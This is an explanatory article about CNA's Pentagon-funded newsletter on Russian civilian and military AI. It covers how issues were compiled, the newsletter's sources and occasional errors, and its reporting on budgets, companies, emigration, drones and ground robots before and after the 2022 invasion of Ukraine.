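# CNA's newsletter "AI and Autonomy in Russia": what it reported, how it was made and who used it

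## How the newsletter began and how an issue was made

*AI and Autonomy in Russia* is an English-language newsletter about Russian civilian and military work on artificial intelligence (AI). The Russia Studies Program at CNA, a non-profit research organisation in Arlington, Virginia, launched it in 2020 as *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* and published it roughly every two weeks until at least September 2022, when Issue 45 appeared. The analysts worked from publicly available press reports, ministry statements and company announcements, nearly all in Russian. They summarised them, grouped them by subject and added short judgments of their own.

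### CNA and the Pentagon's interest in Russian AI

CNA, which runs the Center for Naval Analyses, is unrelated to the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia. *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (Bendett 2021), a briefing with the same title as the newsletter, describes CNA as a federally funded research and development center that serves the Department of the Navy and other US defence agencies. CNA began studying Russia in the 1960s, starting with Soviet naval doctrine. The web page of its *Russia Studies Program*, from about 2021, lists unmanned systems and AI last among eight core subjects, after older ones such as the Russian navy and nuclear strategy. The programme's staff still include native Russian speakers and write both classified and unclassified studies (CNA 2025).

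Russia unveiled a national AI strategy in October 2019. Robert J. Marks, the host of Mind Matters News (2020), opened an interview on Russian military AI with President Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which had worked since 2018 to spread AI through the Defense Department, took Russia's ambitions seriously. *Algorithmic Warfare* (Tadjdeh, 2021) quoted its director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, as saying that the Russian military "seeks to be a leader in weaponizing AI technology".

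CNA's researchers make a more modest case on the project page for *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*. They grant that Russia may not be a main driver of AI innovation, but argue that it prioritises investing in AI and capitalising on new developments. They add that new initiatives come out almost daily, which is a reason to want a newsletter as well as a study. The sponsor's and researchers' statements both date from about 2021, when the newsletter had already run for a year, so JAIC's original request may have given different reasons.

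The newsletter also helped CNA with its own research. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), the book-length report from the same year of work for JAIC, explains that the team set up the newsletter first. By writing it, they learned how ministries, companies, institutes and universities related to one another, and where they needed to do more research.

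### Who paid for it and who wrote it

A standard government form near the front of Issue 5 of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (1 July 2020) lists a Navy contract number (N00014-16-D-5003), the Navy Department as the sponsoring agency, "JAIC" as the sponsor's acronym, and "The Russia Studies Program (Anya Fink)" as the author. The form in Issue 11 (25 September 2020) lists the same names. Issue 30, published in January 2022 under the title *AI and Autonomy in Russia*, still carried the contract number, beside a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' and do not necessarily reflect the views of CNA or the Navy.

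Most people who know the newsletter associate it with Bendett rather than Fink. He was the guest when CNA's podcast, AI with AI (2020), discussed the series that November, and Marks told his listeners that anyone who wants to talk about Russia talks to Bendett. Six of the ten articles and appearances listed on CNA's project page are his. *Samuel Bendett*, a profile from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes him as a CNA adviser who covers Russian military technology, uncrewed systems and AI, and as a specialist on Russian military autonomy for a Defense Department information centre.

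Neither person seems to have written the newsletter alone. No item in Issue 5 has a byline, but small inconsistencies in the source notes suggest several writers. Some notes give the Russian title first with an English translation in brackets, and others do the reverse. The 2021 report has eight authors (Jeffrey Edmonds, Bendett, Fink, Mary Chesnut, Dmitry Gorenburg, Michael Kofman, Kasey Stricklin and Julian Waller), and the newsletter presumably drew on much the same group. Fink's place on the form probably means that she led or coordinated the early issues. The current project page for CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* lists Edmonds, Bendett and Fink as contacts.

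### Numbering, title and format

CNA's public archive starts at Issue 5. The list of back issues under Issue 31 of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) runs from 30 down to 5. Earlier issues certainly existed, since Issue 5 refers readers to Issues 3 and 4 for past coverage of a state programme. Issue 6 of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) also mentions an item from Issue 1 about a laboratory that Huawei had opened with a Moscow university.

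The newsletter very likely began in spring 2020, in early May or a little before. Issues 5, 6 and 7 appeared on 1, 17 and 31 July 2020 and Issue 11 on 25 September, so a new issue came out almost exactly every two weeks. Counting back from Issue 5 at that rate would put Issue 1 on 6 May. Two references in later issues fit this estimate. According to Issue 7 of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), Issue 2 covered a draft standard from May, and according to Issue 6, Issue 4 covered a meeting between Putin and technology executives on 10 June.

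The newsletter changed its title during a break of almost seven months. Issue 22 of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021) came out on 12 March 2021, and Issue 23 of CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2021) followed on 8 October. The team had published its long report in May, and the newsletter seems to have taken its new name from there. The coverage did not need to change, because the military pages had included drones and ground robots since at least Issue 5. The writers still called the newsletter "AI in Russia" in cross-references as late as Issue 31.

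Issue 30, dated 24 January 2022, was the last that CNA offered only as a PDF. From Issue 31, two weeks later, readers could read the text on a web page or download a PDF.

### What was in an issue

Issue 5 of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, listed in the catalogue at 24 pages, contains fourteen numbered items under four headings: governance and legal developments, military and security, corporate and market, and education and training. Each item summarises one story or a few related ones. A source note then gives the author, outlet, date, web address and usually the Russian title with an English translation, so that readers of Russian can find the original. A paragraph labelled "CNA Commentary" follows the note. The issue closes with a "Spotlight", a longer profile of one organisation or weapon. This one profiles the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that CNA compares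 to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

Only two of the fourteen items are military, which may surprise readers who think of the newsletter as a Pentagon product. The proportion stayed low, at six of 34 items in Issue 22 and four of 19 in Issue 23. CNA promised on the cover page to show "in particular" how Russia applies AI to its military capabilities, but the team was covering the whole field in Russia, and most of the public news concerned subsidies, start-ups, hospitals and schools.

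The headings changed slightly over time. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* had a section on international collaboration by Issue 20 (February 2021), and Issue 23 opens with a page of highlights. The more important change for readers is that the writers stopped labelling their commentary. All fourteen items in Issue 5 have a labelled commentary, and Issue 6 still uses the label. By Issue 7 the writers had begun to put their own remarks in the body of the item, after phrases such as "It should be noted that", and by Issue 23 the label was gone.

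CNA may have dropped the label because it had become a burden. The commentary in Issue 5 is uneven, with only one sentence on a meeting between Russian and Japanese officials and almost identical paragraphs for two neighbouring items on education. Without the label, though, readers have to work out which statements come from the Russian source and which are CNA's. Issue 23, for instance, reports that a new course for commanders of drone units lasts five years, "suggesting that it is a full commission pathway". The length of the course comes from the Russian source, but the inference is CNA's.

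### One item, sentence by sentence

The fifth item in CNA's Issue 5 covers AI in military manufacturing and automated command systems. It opens with the writers' own summary, which goes further than the rest of the item can support. They write that Russian companies "have reportedly used AI" to streamline military production and as a decision-making tool in the armed forces' automated control system, and the tense implies that these systems already work.

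The issue then reports its first Russian story, which ran on the military news site Voennoe.rf on 17 June 2020. Rostec, the state defence conglomerate, had joined with Zyfra, a firm that builds AI for industry, to develop a platform for making the engines of the Yak-130 jet trainer. Engineers would load data on new components and assembly conditions into a mathematical model. The system would then build a digital twin of the finished engine and predict whether the real engine would pass its tests. The benefits (fewer physical tests, better engines, faster production) are all still prospective, and the newsletter uses the word "proposed". But the phrase "according to reports" appears only once, near the start. By the middle of the paragraph, the newsletter is describing what the AI "determines" and "analyzes" in the plain present tense, and a hasty reader could mistake a developer's description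 for an observed fact.

The second story, from the newspaper *Izvestiya* on the same day, covers a plan for Ka-52M attack helicopters to control drones in flight. The drones and helicopters could be part of a single information network. Targeting data from across that network would go to one automated command system, which would use "elements of artificial intelligence" to assign forces to a task. The newsletter attributes these claims more closely than those in the first story. It names the newspaper, credits the idea to Russian military experts and adds "according to the proposal" before describing how the command system would work.

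The source note comes next, followed by five sentences of labelled commentary. In the first four, CNA interprets both stories as being about joining up separate systems and replacing manual data entry. It adds that AI in the command systems would help to sort intelligence for a human operator, who makes the decision. In the fifth, CNA reports that such systems "are still undergoing the RDT&E cycle" (research, development, test and evaluation) and that some had been in tests since 2018. A defence official would need this sentence most, and it contradicts most of what the opening sentence implied. CNA cites no source for it, so the reader has to trust the team's knowledge of the field.

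### The sources and their limits

The source notes in Issues 5 and 23 draw on much the same kinds of outlet, fifteen months apart.

| Kind of source | Issue 5 (July 2020) | Issue 23 (October 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| State news agency | TASS | TASS |
| Newspapers and business press | *Izvestiya*, *Kommersant*, *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, *Nezavisimaya Gazeta*, RBC | *Izvestiya*, *Kommersant*, *Vedomosti*, *Forbes*, RBC |
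| Technology trade sites | CNews, TAdviser, D-Russia, VC.ru | CNews, TAdviser, D-Russia, Computerworld Russia |
| Military and space sites | Voennoe.rf, Astronews | VPK.name |
| Government and party bodies | Ministry of Economic Development | The government's Analytical Center, the United Russia party |
| Companies and universities | BFT, Huawei, Far Eastern Federal University | Samsung, Sirius University |

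Issue 6 cites RIA Novosti, the other large state agency. Issue 5 links to a Telegram post, though only as a supplement, long before Telegram became a regular source. The military items in both issues rely entirely on news reports, while the governance items can also cite ministries and official releases. Edmonds and colleagues describe the same imbalance in their long report, where they had plenty of official documents for the chapter on government but mostly press coverage for the chapter on the armed forces.

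Material of this kind is good evidence that somebody in Russia announced something, or secured money for it, on a certain date, but much weaker evidence that a machine works or that soldiers have it. Issue 23 covered a statement by Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the space agency Roscosmos, that Russia's planned orbital station would feature AI and should "demonstrate intelligence at the highest level". The writers added that he had not explained what the AI would do. The next item reported that Roscosmos planned to spend 564,500 roubles, about $7,500, on initial research into robot guards for its facilities. The writers reasoned that so small a sum meant Roscosmos was exploring the idea, not developing a system.

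Because companies had products to sell, the newsletter usually attributed their claims to them. When Cognitive Pilot, a maker of autopilots for farm machinery, opened a Texas subsidiary with the aim of controlling 10 percent of its market by 2027, the newsletter wrote that "company spokespeople believe" its system to be superior to John Deere's. CNA could not test that claim from a trade-press report, but the attribution showed readers whose opinion it was. The newsletter did not always follow this practice. The Spotlight in Issue 5 states as fact that the underwater vehicle Vityaz used onboard AI to navigate by itself at the bottom of the Mariana Trench, and the profile's only footnote leads to the website of the foundation that helped develop the vehicle. A long item in Issue 20 on a state neurotechnology programme is, by the newsletter's own account, a translation of the official results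 of a meeting, and it includes the claim that the programme had met and exceeded its targets.

Commentary was the stronger safeguard, because the team could use it to say that a plan was unrealistic. Issue 6 covered an article by Vitaliy Shpikerman, a retired naval captain, who imagined an AI system that would classify threats at sea and choose the response, from electronic warfare to a change of course. CNA called the concept "very ambitious and difficult to implement", but noted that it matched what the Russian navy said it wanted. Issue 11 discussed an official document on the Russian government's new AI project, which listed research centres for "strong AI", a term for machine intelligence equal to a human's. CNA judged this "overly ambitious" and suspected that the officials meant something less advanced.

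Edmonds and colleagues also warn that many of the Russians who speak and write about AI do not necessarily understand it. For the long report, they consulted CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence about the technical significance of what they read, but they state that the report is not a technical review.

Mistakes also got through. In Issue 5 the writers repeated, without comment, a newspaper's estimate of 498.2 million roubles for the entire 2020 budget of Digital Economy, the national programme that contains the AI project. In Issue 11 they reported that the AI project alone, one of seven in the programme, would receive 22.5 billion roubles from it. Even if that sum was spread over several years, the earlier figure looks far too small. In Issue 23 the source note for the robot guards is a copy of the note for the orbital station. Its three titles all concern the station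 or space robots, so it gives no obvious source for the figure of 564,500 roubles.

Secrecy limited the newsletter's reporting more than anything else. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024) that it was often difficult to tell whether Russia's defence ministry had used AI-enabled weapons at all. Issue 37 of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) faced this problem when it covered a RIA Novosti report that quoted an unnamed military source on a digital catalogue that would let drones recognise NATO equipment automatically. The issue noted that the agency had given no further technical details and had not named the institution that might do the work. It explained that such a system would first need a large set of images of NATO vehicles. It concluded that the Russian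 military could in theory compile one, but that the whole project might take more time and resources than a defence sector under sanctions could immediately provide.

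## What it reported before the invasion, 2020 to early 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, CNA's newsletter carried more items on education and training than on the armed forces. The table counts the items under each heading in Issues 5, 11, 12, 17, 23 and 32, excluding the Spotlight profiles at the end of each issue.

| Issue | Governance | Military and security | Companies and market | Education and training | International | Total |
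|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (July 2020) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | – | 14 |
| 11 (September 2020) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | – | 15 |
| 12 (October 2020) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 17 |
| 17 (December 2020) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 26 |
| 23 (October 2021) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 19 |
| 32 (February 2022) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| All six | 25 | 21 | 25 | 27 | 13 | 111 |

Military and security items make up about a fifth of the total, but seven of those 21 have little to do with the armed forces, including items on a satellite for tracking space debris, drones that inspect pipelines and police cameras in Yalta. All six Spotlights, by contrast, have a defence subject (the Advanced Research Foundation, its Marker ground robot and Sarma underwater vehicle, a naval mine system, a howitzer and a pair of army robots). In September 2020 CNA also devoted all of Issue 10 to an arms exhibition.

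Civilian news was easier to find and, more importantly, it was relevant to CNA's defence sponsor because Russian officials expected the armed forces to borrow from civilian work. CNA reported that Major General Andrei Goncharov, who headed the defence ministry's research directorate for advanced technologies, told a conference at that exhibition that transferring AI from the civilian to the military sphere was important. The same organisations often did both kinds of work. Rostec, the arms conglomerate, also drew up the government's plans for blockchain and the "internet of things", and Southern Federal University developed robot swarms for the defence ministry. A Pentagon analyst who ignored civilian AI would have missed where the Russian military was likely to get its programmers, chips and algorithms. An item in Issue 12 about a neural network in Vladivostok that had learned to paint a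 tiger was less clearly useful to such an analyst.

### State programmes and their budgets

Russian officials kept rewriting the Digital Economy programme, along with the AI federal project. In June 2020 the communications ministry told the regions to expect new goals and seven new indicators for AI, such as the share of larger companies that use it. Natalya Kasperskaya, the head of the programme's working group on information security, complained that with constant changes "it will be difficult to achieve anything", as CNA reported in Issue 5.

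The AI budget shrank as the plans changed. In October 2019 Sber, the state-owned savings bank that drafted most of Russia's AI policy, put the cost of developing AI through 2024 at 392 billion roubles, with 57 billion from the state budget. Its first draft of the AI federal project proposed about 120 billion. The version the government adopted in August 2020 came to 29.4 billion. A month later the draft state budget contained 16.5 billion for the three years to 2023. In December, according to CNA's Issue 17, the government settled on 36.3 billion for 2021 to 2024, or roughly $500 million. Edmonds and colleagues report that in the same month Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko told Putin the project would receive 86.5 billion roubles, including 55 billion from Sber itself, which probably explains the difference.

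The Digital Economy programme had spent only 53.6 percent of its budget by the end of 2019, the worst result of any national programme. In the first nine months of 2020, it spent 20.6 percent of that year's allocation.

Some of the December plan did go ahead. It had set aside 10.2 billion roubles for pilot projects, half of it from outside the federal budget, and 7.3 billion for research centres. Issue 23, ten months later, covers subsidies of over 5 billion roubles ($70 million) for companies that adopt AI and over 7 billion ($96 million) for research institutions. These look like the same two budget lines. Universities and institutes had submitted 36 bids for six places. Two weeks later, in Issue 24, CNA named the winners, four of them in Moscow, and remarked that none was unexpected. By then the team had followed the AI project for more than a year, from its drafts to its recipients.

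### Companies, foreign partners and the shortage of specialists

Sber appears under almost every heading. It wrote the national AI strategy and the draft of the federal project, and it stood to earn a great deal from both. CNA reported in Issue 11 that by August 2020 Sber was using AI in all its credit decisions and had lent 274 billion roubles with its help. In December, Sber opened its supercomputer, Christofari, to outside developers. Putin, meanwhile, reminded Sber's chief executive, German Gref, that the company was first of all a bank.

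Yandex, Russia's main search engine, had the strongest technical record of the companies that CNA covered regularly. In November 2020 it moved its search to a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's chatbots. The following summer the American bank Morgan Stanley valued its self-driving business at $7 billion and ranked it among the world's top ten. Cognitive Pilot, which Sber partly owned, installed autopilots in combine harvesters in the Russian Far East and formed an alliance with Fitsco, a Chinese maker of rail signals. It planned to sell its farm autopilots in the United States, at first through eBay, for $11,000 to $16,000 each, about half the price of the leading US systems.

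These companies depended heavily on foreign partners. Sber had built Christofari with the American chip maker Nvidia. In September 2021 MTS, a mobile operator, announced a $100 million fund for AI start-ups worldwide. It put the first $10 million into Kneron, a chip designer in San Diego, in return for the exclusive right to supply Kneron's chip in Russia. The face-recognition firms VisionLabs and NtechLab both advertised their results in tests by the US standards agency NIST as proof of quality.

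Huawei and Samsung both trained students in Russia. Huawei's new AI course at a college in Yekaterinburg had produced ten certified graduates by June 2020. CNA commented that the company was using such partnerships to draw on Russian talent for its own research. In exchange, Russian universities received money and access to a global company. By autumn 2021, Samsung was running training programmes at 22 universities.

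Russia could hardly spare these students, since it was short of 500,000 to 1 million IT specialists a year, according to Issue 23. About 500 schools had begun to teach AI that September, Moscow State University was making a basic course compulsory for all full-time students, and the government planned 116 AI hackathons (short programming contests) by 2024. Most of the education items are good evidence of how many courses and contests Russia started, but they rarely cover what graduates did next, so readers could not tell whether the shortage was easing.

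### Military AI

The Advanced Research Foundation proposed four priorities for AI in March 2018: image recognition, speech recognition, control of autonomous systems, and maintenance and logistics for weapons. Its ground robot, Marker, was a platform for testing several of these. In Issue 11, CNA described how a soldier could designate a target for Marker from his own weapon. The robot could carry a machine gun, anti-tank missiles or grenade launchers, and developers planned for it to launch small drones. They also wanted groups of five Markers to share information and carry out a task without direct control.

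CNA's fullest account of military AI before the war is its special issue on Army-2020, the defence ministry's annual exhibition, which drew nearly 1.5 million people that August. Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu said afterwards that Russia had robots with "elements of artificial intelligence" that could do a soldier's job, and promised large contracts for drones and robots by the end of the year. The head of the ministry's armament directorate described the "intellectualization of weapons" as an influence on the armament programme for 2024 to 2033. But only a handful of the exhibition's more than 70 round tables had AI in their titles.

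CNA was somewhat skeptical of the exhibits. The makers of the Resonance-N radar, already in service in the Arctic, said that it learned from its errors and could potentially track the American F-35 stealth fighter. CNA observed that Russian developers "tend to inflate some of their products' characteristics". Another company, RTI, was developing a system to predict pandemics and political events from news reports, and CNA pointed out that fake news could easily fool it.

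Rostec showed a neural network for controlling groups of combat robots and said it made them three times as effective. CNA could not check this claim, but noted that some Russian defence companies used Google software for their neural networks and foreign processors in their drones. Imported products could contain back doors, and sanctions could cut off the supply. The ministry had already begun to favour systems without foreign components, as part of the import substitution policy that followed the Western sanctions of 2014. One example was RTI's videoconferencing system, which was built on Russian Elbrus chips.

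It was less clear how autonomous the machines would be. In the same issue, CNA described human control as the standard approach in Russia but added that the ministry's research institutes were discussing an ever smaller role for operators. The state news agency TASS reported from the exhibition that Okhotnik, a heavy combat drone due to enter service in 2024, would be able to find and attack certain targets "fully autonomously". By December, Okhotnik had flown with simulated air-to-air missiles, and Russian military sources now said that the pilot of an accompanying Su-57 fighter would make the final decision to fire. CNA reported this in Issue 17 but suspected that the drone might act more independently if combat required it. The sources may have been describing different modes of the same aircraft, or a design that was not yet settled.

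Many of these machines never went into production. An unmanned version of the Armata tank passed its tests in 2020, but Rostec's chief executive said it would remain a technology demonstrator. CNA explained that Russian ground robots often remained demonstrators, and it expected the ministry to study the tank's weaknesses as it had studied the Uran-9 robot's after trials in Syria in 2018.

Issue 23 covered a new course for drone-unit commanders, which did not involve AI. The Ryazan airborne school was training officers specifically to lead companies and platoons of unmanned aircraft. Until then, soldiers in such units had learned to work with drones only as a secondary specialty. The course was still a trial, but it is better evidence than any exhibit at Army-2020 that Russia intended to make drones a permanent part of its forces.

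### The 2021 report

Edmonds and colleagues based their long report on more than twenty newsletters, as well as legal documents, military journals, conference proceedings and product information. The report opens with a chapter on Russian power for readers who know AI better than they know Russia. Later chapters cover law and government, the network of AI organisations, education, the private sector, the armed forces and international cooperation. The balance of topics is quite different from the newsletter's, with the military chapter filling 76 of the 179 pages of main text and two of the four appendices listing defence organisations and weapons.

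The authors traced the shortage of specialists to emigration, the after-effects of the Soviet collapse and the uneven spread of Russia's population. They expected the shortage to hold back innovation "for some time" despite the new courses. On funding, they found that the state and its companies led almost everything, and that some Russians feared this would discourage risk-taking. They also predicted that some ministries would exaggerate their progress to get more money. That warning is useful to the newsletter's readers because ministries are among its main sources.

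On hardware, they mainly argued that Russia was good at research and prototypes but poor at serial production, often because one supplier failed to deliver an essential component. As a result, the defence ministry left perhaps 5 percent of its budget unspent each year. Rostec's decision to stop at a demonstrator of the unmanned Armata fits this pattern, though Rostec did not cite production problems as the reason.

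According to the authors, the armed forces put most emphasis on managing information for commanders and on autonomy. Russian strategists wanted "information dominance on the battlefield", which meant using the mass of available data to protect their own forces and denying the enemy the same advantage. Most thought a person should stay in the decision cycle, for military and ethical reasons. Others thought full autonomy was inevitable, partly because of what they believed the United States intended.

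Overall, Edmonds and colleagues judged that Russia was "not positioned to produce AI-related breakthroughs" but could follow closely behind the leaders and benefit from their work. Russia spent only about 1 percent of its GDP on research and development. They thought the necessary investment and reforms were unlikely in the near term, in effect forecasting that Russia would not soon catch up with the United States or China.

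They were more worried about what Russia might do with other countries' inventions. They argued that Russia had contributed little to the basic research behind the internet yet had become a leader in using it as a weapon, and could do the same with AI. A footnote credits this analogy to Gregory Allen, the head of strategy and communications at JAIC, the report's sponsor. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because hackers can do a great deal with ordinary computers, whereas an army that wants thousands of intelligent drones needs chips and production lines, and the authors had found Russian production inadequate.

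### Issue 32, three days before the invasion

CNA published Issue 32 on 21 February 2022. The issue opened with the technology sanctions that the United States was threatening to impose, but did not mention Ukraine. *Izvestiya* had reported that Sber was rehearsing the loss of foreign software and electronics from Microsoft, Nvidia, VMware, SAP, Oracle and Intel. The results were unknown. Experts quoted by the newspaper expected hardware to be the greater problem, because Russia could not produce enough of its own.

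The military pages were far more optimistic. Kronstadt, the country's largest drone manufacturer, had already delivered its Orion combat drone to the armed forces and hoped to fly a larger model, Sirius, in May. Sirius would form part of a reconnaissance-strike contour, a network that passes targets from a sensor to a weapon in near real time. The drone would find targets on land or at sea, and crewed aircraft would carry out most of the strikes. Kronstadt said it used only domestic components. CNA attributed the claim to the company's press releases but did not question it, though CNA had reported on the foreign processors in Russian drones eighteen months earlier.

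Another arms maker, Kalashnikov, had received permission to export the KUB, a small drone that explodes on its target. The company said the KUB had proved effective in Syria, but the Russian military, which had priority over foreign buyers, was still waiting for its first delivery.

In a separate CNA paper that month, *Russian Military Autonomy in a Ukraine Conflict*, Edmonds and Bendett (2022) expected that in a war in Ukraine, Russia would use many of the unmanned systems it had tried in Syria and perhaps test new ones.

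## How coverage changed after the invasion of February 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine, military and security items made up 15 percent of the newsletter's items (22 of 146) in six issues from March to September 2022, compared with 19 percent in the six earlier issues. These counts again leave out the Spotlights. By this time the newsletter listed education and training under the heading "human capital".

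| Issue | Governance | Military and security | Companies and market | Human capital | International | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 33 (7 March) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Issue 34 (21 March) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 19 |
| Issue 37 (2 May) | 7 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 31 |
| Issue 42 (18 July) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 19 |
| Issue 43 (8 August) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 28 |
| Issue 45 (7 September) | 2 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 9 | 33 |
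| All six | 20 | 22 | 45 | 27 | 32 | 146 |
| Six pre-war issues | 25 | 21 | 25 | 27 | 13 | 111 |

A different choice of issues could easily erase a four-point gap. The content of the military items did change. A third of the earlier ones have little to do with the armed forces, whereas nearly all the wartime ones concern weapons, training or defence research, and about ten concern the fighting in Ukraine. Issue 42 has only three military items, but all three deal with the war.

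The coverage took a few weeks to change. Issue 33 came out eleven days after the invasion, and most of it resembled earlier issues. It reported that Putin had discussed AI with Brazil's president and that the mobile operator MTS was planning data centres with KT of South Korea. In Issue 34, two weeks later, sanctions came up in almost every section.

### Sanctions relief and import substitution

After the invasion, the governance pages shifted from covering targets for the spread of AI to covering measures to keep technology companies in business. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin took charge of a headquarters for countering sanctions, and the government set aside 21.5 billion roubles for cheap loans to digital companies and mortgages for their staff. It also allowed "parallel imports", which are goods brought in without the intellectual property owner's permission.

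The most striking budget increase that CNA reported may not have been an increase. Under a headline about a "massive increase", CNA reported in Issue 37 that the AI federal project, originally allocated 5.26 billion roubles, would now offer 1,200 companies more than 17 billion. CNA noted that Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko had not disclosed where the extra money came from. However, the 5.26 billion looks like a budget for one year, while another item in the same issue describes the 17 billion as grants for the years up to 2024. In Issue 34, CNA had listed AI support of 1.9, 1.5 and 1.7 billion roubles, citing a TASS report on grants for 2022. Three years at 5.26 billion would come to almost 16 billion, and the government's plan of December 2020 had reserved a similar sum for pilot projects and research centres. CNA did not compare these figures, though most of them had appeared in its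 own back issues. It also attributed the change to a "State Planning Committee", the name of a Soviet body that was abolished in 1991.

Import substitution became the most common subject in the company pages. The petrochemical company SIBUR said that its network of industrial sensors was now entirely Russian, and VK, a social media company, was building a cloud platform from open-source components. Rostec had designed a router to resist hackers, but its arrangements to produce it in Taiwan had broken down. Rostelecom, the state telecommunications company, stopped work on several regional data centres because of the unstable economy and a shortage of imported equipment.

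Alexander Kuleshov, the rector of the technology institute Skoltech, argued against trying to replace every import. He told a forum in St Petersburg that if he could make 99 percent of a product but had to buy the last 1 percent, he still did not have the product. CNA reported in Issue 42 that he thought Russia could not close the gap in microelectronics and should instead identify and make the two or three critical parts that it could not buy from friendly countries. His point applies to a light reconnaissance drone that the arms maker Almaz-Antey announced in August. The company said that 90 percent of the components were Russian but, as CNA noted, did not describe the other 10 percent.

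The newsletter still covered ordinary civilian AI. In June Yandex released YaLM, a language model with 100 billion parameters, for anyone to use. Issue 45 reported the release but gave far more space to a plan to split Yandex into a Russian company and a foreign one, since its founder and several executives were by then living in Israel.

### Departing partners and "friendly" countries

Foreign partners left quickly. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ended its work with Skoltech the day after the invasion began. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, stopped supplying Russia and stopped making the Russian-designed Elbrus and Baikal processors. According to an industry association that CNA cited in Issue 34, Russia had enough processors for one or two years but enough hard disks and memory for only three or four months.

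Chinese organisations were cautious about dealing with Russia because they feared American penalties. The president of the Russian Academy of Sciences said that the academy's Chinese partners had frozen joint projects. Huawei put Russian employees on leave for a month in the spring. In the summer the trade site CNews reported that Huawei had 50% more staff in Russia than a year earlier but had stopped deliveries. CNA described the company's position as "ambiguous".

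The digital ministry wanted to replace lost Western customers with buyers in the Middle East, South-East Asia, Latin America and Africa, and proposed putting "digital attachés" in Russian trade missions. A survey of 171 software companies, covered in Issue 45, found a small shift in companies' intentions in that direction. The share that wanted to enter South and East Asian markets rose from 5.3 to 9.6 percent in a year, while the share interested in the United States and Canada fell from 6.8 to 1.8 percent. HRlink, which makes personnel software, had already abandoned the United Arab Emirates because labour there was too cheap for businesses to see much value in the product. Other companies registered in neutral countries to keep selling to the West.

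### Programmers and the draft

The human capital pages still covered courses and hackathons, including 36 planned for 2022 in one series, but they now also covered emigration. IT specialists were exchanging advice on Telegram about how to leave, and Putin signed a decree offering those who stayed cheap mortgages and exemption from conscription. According to Issue 37, a man aged 18 to 27 could apply for the exemption if he had a degree in an approved specialty and had worked for accredited IT companies for at least 11 months.

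Issue 36 reported that Yevgeny Prigozhin, a wealthy businessman, had drafted a law under which specialists would need permission from the Federal Security Service to take a job with a foreign company. The digital ministry and Chernyshenko objected, and critics feared that such restrictions would drive more people out of the country.

Nobody had a reliable count of the people who had left. CNA said in one item in Issue 37 that about 70,000 had left in February, and in another that at least 70,000 had left in February and March together. Mishustin announced in May that 85 percent had come back. CNA wrote in Issue 43 that it could not confirm such figures, and a month later it found a good reason to doubt them. The finance ministry was proposing a 30 percent tax on people who worked from abroad for Russian employers and paid no income tax in Russia, and CNA reasoned that the government would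 hardly be so concerned if most of the emigrants had returned.

CNA also gave space to opponents of the war. In Issue 34 it printed in full an open letter against the invasion from 2,592 staff, students and graduates of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. In August the United States sanctioned the institute for its work for the Russian military, including on drones.

### Drones, artillery and mine-clearing robots

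Shortly before the war, CNA published a paper that devoted about four pages to drones that find targets for artillery and only about a page each to ground and underwater vehicles. Despite that paper's forecast, CNA's analysts had "little reporting" on unmanned systems in Ukraine when they wrote Issue 33, and admitted they were "surprised".

They did know how Russian forces had rehearsed reconnaissance-strike contours in the preceding weeks, in Kaliningrad, Belarus and Crimea. In such a contour, a drone, usually an Orlan-10 with a range of up to 120 kilometres, finds a target and sends its coordinates to an artillery control point. The guns or rocket launchers fire, the drone operator corrects their aim, and the crews move before the enemy can locate them. None of these steps requires AI, so reports of such strikes are evidence about drones and communications, not about machine intelligence.

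CNA's view of the contours changed as reports came in. In late March it was unsure whether Russia was using them in Ukraine at all, since the Ukrainians had shot down or captured so many drones. In April it saw more drones helping with targeting but did not know how well the drones worked with the artillery. By May it described the contours as widespread on both sides, and by August as standard practice.

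Russia used ground robots mainly to clear mines. The small Kobra searched for explosives and inspected buildings before soldiers went in, and the larger Uran-6 cleared wide areas of Donbas and southern Ukraine. The Marker robot was still in trials. CNA reported in Issue 42 that the National Guard had drawn up requirements for a production version that would patrol important sites and intercept drones.

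Both armies also flew thousands of small commercial drones, especially the Mavic made by the Chinese company DJI. Soldiers used them to scout, direct artillery and drop munitions. Russia had developed rifles to jam small drones after encountering such drones in Syria, and CNA thought it strange that the rifles were absent early in the war. The Spotlight in Issue 43 describes two that appeared in July. One of them, the Stupor, has a range of two kilometres and blocks the signals a drone needs for control and navigation, so that the drone drifts and usually comes down. CNA did not know how many of the rifles had reached the front.

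Russia had too few drone pilots. In Issue 45 CNA profiled "Dronnitsa", an event that pro-Russian volunteers had organised for 1 to 5 September at Lake Ilmen, near Veliky Novgorod. They wanted to bring together commercial-drone pilots from Russia and the occupied parts of Donetsk and Luhansk, and above all to train instructors. The programme included drone swarms and computer vision, and the organisers hoped to build a video archive for training pilots and machine-learning systems. CNA thought the defence ministry would probably take part. The issue came out two days after the event ended but describes it as still to come, so it contains nothing on who came or what they learned.

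### Telegram and claims from the front

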